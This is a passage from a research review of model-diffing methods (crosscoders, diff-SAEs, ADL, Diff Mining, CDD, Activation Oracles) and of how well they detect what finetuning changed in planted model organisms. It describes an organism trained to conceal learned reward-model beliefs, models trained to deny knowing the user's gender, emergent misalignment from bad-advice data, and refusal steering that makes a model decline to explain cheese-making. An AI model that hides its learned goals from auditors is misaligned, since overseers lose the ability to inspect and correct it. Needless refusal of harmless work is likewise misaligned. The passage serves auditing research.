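Many of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret. Several concern refusal. One activates strongly on "How to build a bomb?" but not on "Why are men so evil?", while another, for stereotypes, does the reverse. A third activates on sensitive topics generally, including the question of whether sex should hurt, and a fourth activates only after the model has refused.

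Another latent detects false information from the user. Its activation is about 48 for a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and zero for one that it is in Paris. The latent for personal questions reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". A different latent detects questions that the model lacks the information to answer. It responds to a question about the current gold price but not to one about what determines the price.

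Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two refusal latents, adding each to its activations while asking how to make cheese. With the latent for harmful requests, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety precautions among other things. With the stereotype latent, at five times the strength, it warned against generalizing about groups of people before moving on to the cheese. In both cases it eventually gave some sort of answer. These results are a good sign that the two latents encode different reasons for refusing, though they come from only one prompt.

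Around 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Minder and colleagues tested how much these markers matter by using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap as the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more. The chat model seems to gather much of the information it needs about a request at these markers, just before it starts to reply.

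In a side experiment in the June 2025 post, Dumas and colleagues replaced the base model's layers one by one with layers from the chat model. When they had replaced half, the model began to follow instructions, but at first it answered "Who trained you?" by naming OpenAI and ChatGPT. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only once they had replaced 20 to 25 layers. They suspect that the chat layers had represented "I am a chatbot", and that the remaining base layers turned this into the name of the chatbot most common in the base model's training data.

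Chat training may not have added all of these concepts. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an old concept that has started to appear in new situations. They also examined only the middle layers of fairly small models.

### Is a crosscoder the right tool?

After repairing the crosscoder, Dumas and colleagues doubted that it should be the default. Its dictionary has limited capacity, and a shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations. Training therefore favors a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. As a result, a concept specific to the chat model has to be unusually frequent or important to be included in the dictionary. Minder and colleagues had tried letting each model select its latents separately, which produced more chat-only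 latents but no more genuine ones.

The post also describes a simpler alternative. Dumas and colleagues subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's at every token and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. This "diff-SAE" closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Its reconstruction error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's error closed as much as its reconstruction. (The percentages need not add up to 100, because KL divergence isn't additive.) The diff-SAE also had many more chat-specific latents, which might have explained its lead. To test this, they trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total, and it still closed 82%.

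The test favors the diff-SAE because it measures how well a method rebuilds the difference between two activations. A diff-SAE is trained to do this, while 62,373 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents are shared between the two models. Shared latents are of little use to someone who only wants to know what finetuning changed, but a diff-SAE cannot show how each model represents a concept they have in common.

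Later results mostly support using the activation difference. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also found diff-SAEs far better at isolating a hidden behavior, but tested only a tiny model and compared them only with an L1 crosscoder. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added the difference to the crosscoder's training loss and tested it on ten models with known, narrow changes. This version found a relevant latent in all ten, while standard BatchTopK crosscoders found one in only four or five, which fits the two empty rows in the table above. However, it performed only about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, a method from Dumas and Minder's second MATS paper that needs no dictionary.

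Crosscoders still have one clear advantage over subtraction in that they can compare unrelated models. Subtraction makes sense only when one model descends from the other, or both from the same parent, because otherwise their activations are not comparable number by number. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders on unrelated models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their findings included a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. They adopted BatchTopK from Minder and colleagues, and reserved part of the dictionary for each model to counter the crosscoder's bias toward shared latents. In a synthetic test this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, usually with more false positives. *SharedSAE* (September 2026) still described crosscoders as the standard tool for model diffing.

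A simpler way to compare two models is to have a language model read their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which Nanda coauthored, compares this baseline with a method that uses SAEs. Both models in each pair answered 1,000 real user prompts. In the baseline, a language model described how the answers differed, and the method grouped these descriptions into general hypotheses. The SAE method passed the answers through a separate "reader" model and compared which of its SAE latents were active. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well. The baseline described behavior, such as a tendency to give dangerous advice, while the SAE method often picked out particular words or punctuation. Only the baseline detected that one finetuned model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

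Neither method used the internals of the models under comparison, so this isn't direct evidence against crosscoders or diff-SAEs, but it does raise the standard for them. Anyone who reads enough of Gemma's answers will notice that it refuses harmful requests and corrects false statements. A dictionary that takes hours of GPU time to train should reveal something the answers don't, or show what produces the behavior, as Dumas's patching experiments began to do.

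Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on a version of Gemma finetuned to assume its user was a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, because it never appeared in the answers they collected. The researchers think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

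## Reading a model's finetuning from its activations and outputs

Researchers often test diffing methods on model organisms, models that they finetune to have a known unusual property. The name comes from biology, where researchers study convenient species such as fruit flies and mice in the hope that the results carry over to others. Interpretability researchers similarly hope that a method that finds a planted property will also find one that a developer introduced by accident.

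In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 organisms built on seven models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They came from four families:

- Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents that present them as true.
- Six learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated topics.
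- Six learned to play a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One acquired a preference for cats by training on nothing but sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

One of the false-fact organisms learned bad advice about baking cakes. According to its 40,000 training documents, professionals set the oven to 450°F, use butter straight from the freezer, add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and cool the finished cake in the freezer. Stewart Slocum trained this family of organisms and, with Minder, Dumas and colleagues, wrote *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies how deeply language models believe facts that researchers implant in them.

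### The Activation Difference Lens

The method in the traces paper, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), compares the original and finetuned models on text that has nothing to do with the finetuning. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all N texts:

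δ_j = (1/N) Σ_i (h_ij^ft − h_ij^orig).

Averaging mostly removes what depends on the particular text, leaving a constant shift that the finetuned model adds regardless of the input. This shift also appears at later positions, but generally less clearly.

To turn these five vectors into words, they used Patchscope, which starts from a prompt in which every item is repeated:

man → man 1135 → 1135 hello → hello ?

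They replaced the activation of the final question mark with δ_j, scaled to a suitable strength. The prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the model's most likely next tokens tend to name the concept the vector represents. Words from the prompt can also influence the result, so they used three different prompts and kept only the tokens that ranked high with all of them. For a cake organism built on Gemma 3 1B, the top token was "Culinary", and the list also included the Korean words for art and science. The logit lens gave similar but weaker results on the same vectors.

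In the other half of ADL, steering, Minder and colleagues added a multiple of δ_j to every token's activation while the finetuned model answered 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered cake model began its answer with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". They searched for the highest strength at which at least eight out of ten answers were still coherent, because too much steering produces gibberish and too little changes nothing. Across the organisms, steered answers resembled the finetuning data far more than unsteered answers did.

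A language model given the finetuning topic rated 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens as relevant to that topic, depending on the organism family and model. These figures are for the best of the five positions, so a typical position would score somewhat lower.

### What an agent could work out

Anyone who already knows about the cakes will easily find them in a list of tokens. For a fairer test, Minder and colleagues gave the ADL results to a GPT-5 agent that had no hint of the topic. The agent could also question the original and finetuned models, and each prompt to the pair counted as one interaction. A second language model graded the agent's description of the finetuning from 1 to 5. The comparison agent saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the ADL results.

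| Agent | Interactions | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To get a grade of 2 on the cake organism, the agent only has to say that the finetuning was about cooking. A grade of 4 requires about a quarter of the false facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. In the Gemma example above, the agent described technical, scientific-sounding dessert instructions and scored 3. ADL usually reveals the topic of the finetuning, but less often the specific content the model was taught.

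According to the abstract, ADL makes the agent over 30 times better at identifying details. This ratio depends on the 1% in the last row. One percent of 33 organisms is less than one organism, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs, and a few more successes would change the ratio a lot. With GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, the same comparison gave 60% against 6% in a single run, so the advantage is clearly large but its exact size is uncertain.

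According to the paper's contribution note, Minder ran the experiments. Dumas gave strategic feedback throughout, helped with the manuscript, and implemented the emergent misalignment evaluations in one of the appendices, which concern how weak the model organisms are.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document for the cake organism is about cake, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing "cake" all the time, rather than only when cake is relevant. It continues to represent "cake" on ordinary web text.

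If this is right, removing the shift should make the model worse at predicting its finetuning documents and better at predicting everything else. They tested this by replacing the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h_new = P h_orig + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

Here P extracts the part of a vector that points along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. The replacement made predictions of the finetuning documents worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in Qwen and Llama but made them slightly worse in Gemma. As a control, they repeated the replacement along the difference between two randomly chosen activations. This had little effect in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it harmed predictions on ordinary text about as much as the replacement along δ. Gemma's activations had moved so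 far during finetuning that replacing any part of them was disruptive, so its result on ordinary text is weak evidence about overfitting.

If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should also weaken it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to the 40,000 false documents, and even 4,000 extra samples reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. With twice as much web text as false documents, steering produced little more than the original model's usual answers.

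In Llama 3.2 1B, just the first 4,000 samples of added text reduced the trace to the baseline, but they also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. This trade-off was much milder in Qwen and Gemma. Using fewer false documents had the same drawback. Blocking the five δ directions during finetuning left a substantial trace.

Dumas also evaluated the organisms trained on bad advice, with unrelated chat conversations added to their training data. The trace became weaker, but the agent with ADL still scored higher than the comparison agent did with 50 interactions. The misaligned behavior mostly survived. Its frequency depended much more on the kind of bad advice than on whether the training data was mixed, and was highest for financial advice and lowest for medical advice. At least for these models, a researcher could have made the organism more realistic without losing its intended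 behavior.

### Ordinary chat training leaves little to read

Commercial chatbots are trained on a broader range of data than 40,000 documents about one subject. When Minder and colleagues applied ADL to the base and chat versions of three models, they found no clear trace of chat training. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases in Qwen, such as "under the condition", which may or may not be related to chat.

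They also compared some of the false-fact organisms with the base model instead of the chat model, so the difference included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false documents. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. So about 20 million tokens of documents on one topic left a clearer trace in the difference than all of the chat training did.

Three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to food, medical or satellite images fell in between, with faint traces. With no interactions, the agent with ADL did better than the comparison agent did with 50, but it lost most of this advantage when it had five interactions. It could not send images, so it often described an image in words and asked the models to describe it back.

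ADL works partly because these organisms are unusually easy to read. Any method tested on them could score well by detecting the constant shift, then fail on a model with more varied training. Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix as much unrelated data as possible into the training data while checking that the organism keeps its intended property.

### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* takes on these harder, mixed organisms. Kocher and colleagues compare the models' logits, the token scores that a model turns into probabilities. The original and finetuned models must share a vocabulary, but the method needs no access to their activations. In its simpler version, called Top-K, it works as follows:

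1. Take 1,000 ordinary web texts and run both models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 places where the models predict a next token.
2. At each place, subtract the original model's logit from the finetuned model's for every token in the vocabulary, and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists.
4. Keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

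These numbers are the recommended defaults. The method can detect changes far too small to affect what the model writes. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "cake" from one in a billion to one in a million. The model would still almost never write the word, but the word's logit would have risen by about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and that may well put it near the top of the list.

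On the cake organism, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio, from only false documents to twice as much web text as false documents. An agent given Diff Mining's tokens also scored higher at every ratio. This comparison covers only one family of organisms, all based on Qwen3 1.7B, and uses the logit-lens version of ADL. Patchscope gave stronger results in the earlier paper, so Diff Mining's lead over the full ADL method could be smaller.

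An auditing game provided a harder test. Its organism, based on Llama 3.3 70B, had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and was then trained to hide these claims. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Diff Mining's list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, and Kocher and colleagues could match the list to at least a third of the 52 claims. However, they already knew the claims. An auditor who didn't would get a useful lead from "chocolate", but would still have to find out what the model believes about it.

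The results also depend on the choice of texts. One of the 52 claims was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a color word, and color words reached the top of the list only when the texts were in Spanish or a mixture of languages. Because step 3 counts how often a token appears, it favors changes that show up nearly everywhere. The list could easily miss a behavior with a rare trigger if the texts don't contain that trigger.

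Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens that tend to rise together. For an organism with false facts about both cakes and code comments, this produced one group for baking and another for programming. A further group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

Greg Kocher conceived the method and ran most of the work. Dumas contributed ideas and guidance, ran several experiments and helped review the paper. The ADL and Diff Mining experiments both use the diffing-toolkit, which Minder and Dumas built for comparing models.

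### Activation Oracles and Contrastive Decoding Diffing

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about activations. They insert activations from the model under study into the oracle's prompt, followed by a question in plain English. The oracle trains on about a million examples. In some of them, it predicts the text just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Its training includes no activations from finetuned models.

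Dumas and Minder implemented the experiments in which the oracle reads activation differences. They put the oracle into the agent setup from the traces paper, in place of Patchscope and steering, and asked it "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" They tested it on six models trained on bad advice mixed with 50% chat data. The oracle and ADL both scored about 2 out of 5, slightly better than agents without access to the internals. The oracle needed no model-specific tuning, whereas ADL needs about 100 trial answers to find a good steering strength. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often gives wrong answers and does not indicate when it is unsure.

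A score above 2 requires noticing that something is wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because five of the six models behaved normally outside their topic. In Dumas's earlier evaluations, the misalignment had mostly survived mixing. The difference may come from the models or the amount of chat data, so researchers should probably check each mixed organism separately.

The oracle was also tested on Gemma models that had learned to assume the user's gender and deny knowing it. It identified the gender more often than earlier methods that use a model's internals. Kempf and colleagues could not detect a similar assumption from a model's answers, and this result supports their suggestion that the internals would have revealed it.

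A rival method from May 2026 needs only the output probabilities. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, introduce Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), which makes the finetuned model write text resembling its training data. They leave out the markers that normally frame a chat and start the model off with nothing, or with a single word such as "The" or "In". They then choose each token using

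log p_CDD = (1 + β) log p_ft − β log p_orig + constant.

With β = 1, the default, a token's weight is p_ft² / p_orig. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 in both models, while finetuning raises another's from 0.02 to 0.2. Their weights are 0.4 and 2, so CDD picks the second token five times as often as the first, even though the finetuned model alone would pick the first twice as often as the second. To avoid nonsense, CDD excludes any token whose probability in the finetuned model is less than a tenth of that of the most likely token.

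On the 20 false-fact organisms, CDD often recovered exact names and numbers. It averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of them, under a rubric that requires such details, while ADL's mean score was 2.4. Brzozowski and colleagues report that CDD beat ADL on 19 organisms, but they list equal scores for one of those. CDD was also about 170 times faster on the smaller models. These were the original organisms, with no web text mixed in, so the result doesn't show how well CDD would work on the mixed ones used to test Diff Mining.

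CDD also recovered a detail that nobody had meant to implant. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the outputs, as a cake researcher in one organism and the chair of a drug committee in another. The language model that wrote the synthetic documents had reused her across unrelated topics, and she appears in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five topics. For the fifth, cake, she appears in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the organisms' outputs, so how often a detail appears in CDD's output is a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data.

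### Side effects in AuditBench models

In forum comments from around 2026, Dumas reports that diffing agents found other unintended changes, or "side quirks", in AuditBench, a set of models with planted quirks for testing auditing methods. The AuditBench models based on Qwen, a Chinese model, often answered questions about the Chinese Communist Party that the original model refuses, and their answers favored the party. Dumas calls part of this evidence anecdotal and gives no counts.

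As far as Dumas knows, the training data contained neither harmful requests nor questions about the CCP. Dumas recalls that it came from a version of Claude Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing, and suggests that the Qwen models may have picked up this willingness through subliminal learning. Dumas also raises the possibility that any finetuning weakens Qwen's refusals and exposes pro-CCP answers that were already there. Finetuning Qwen on similar data from a model that refuses harmful requests would help distinguish between these explanations. If Qwen still stopped refusing, subliminal learning would not be needed to explain the change.
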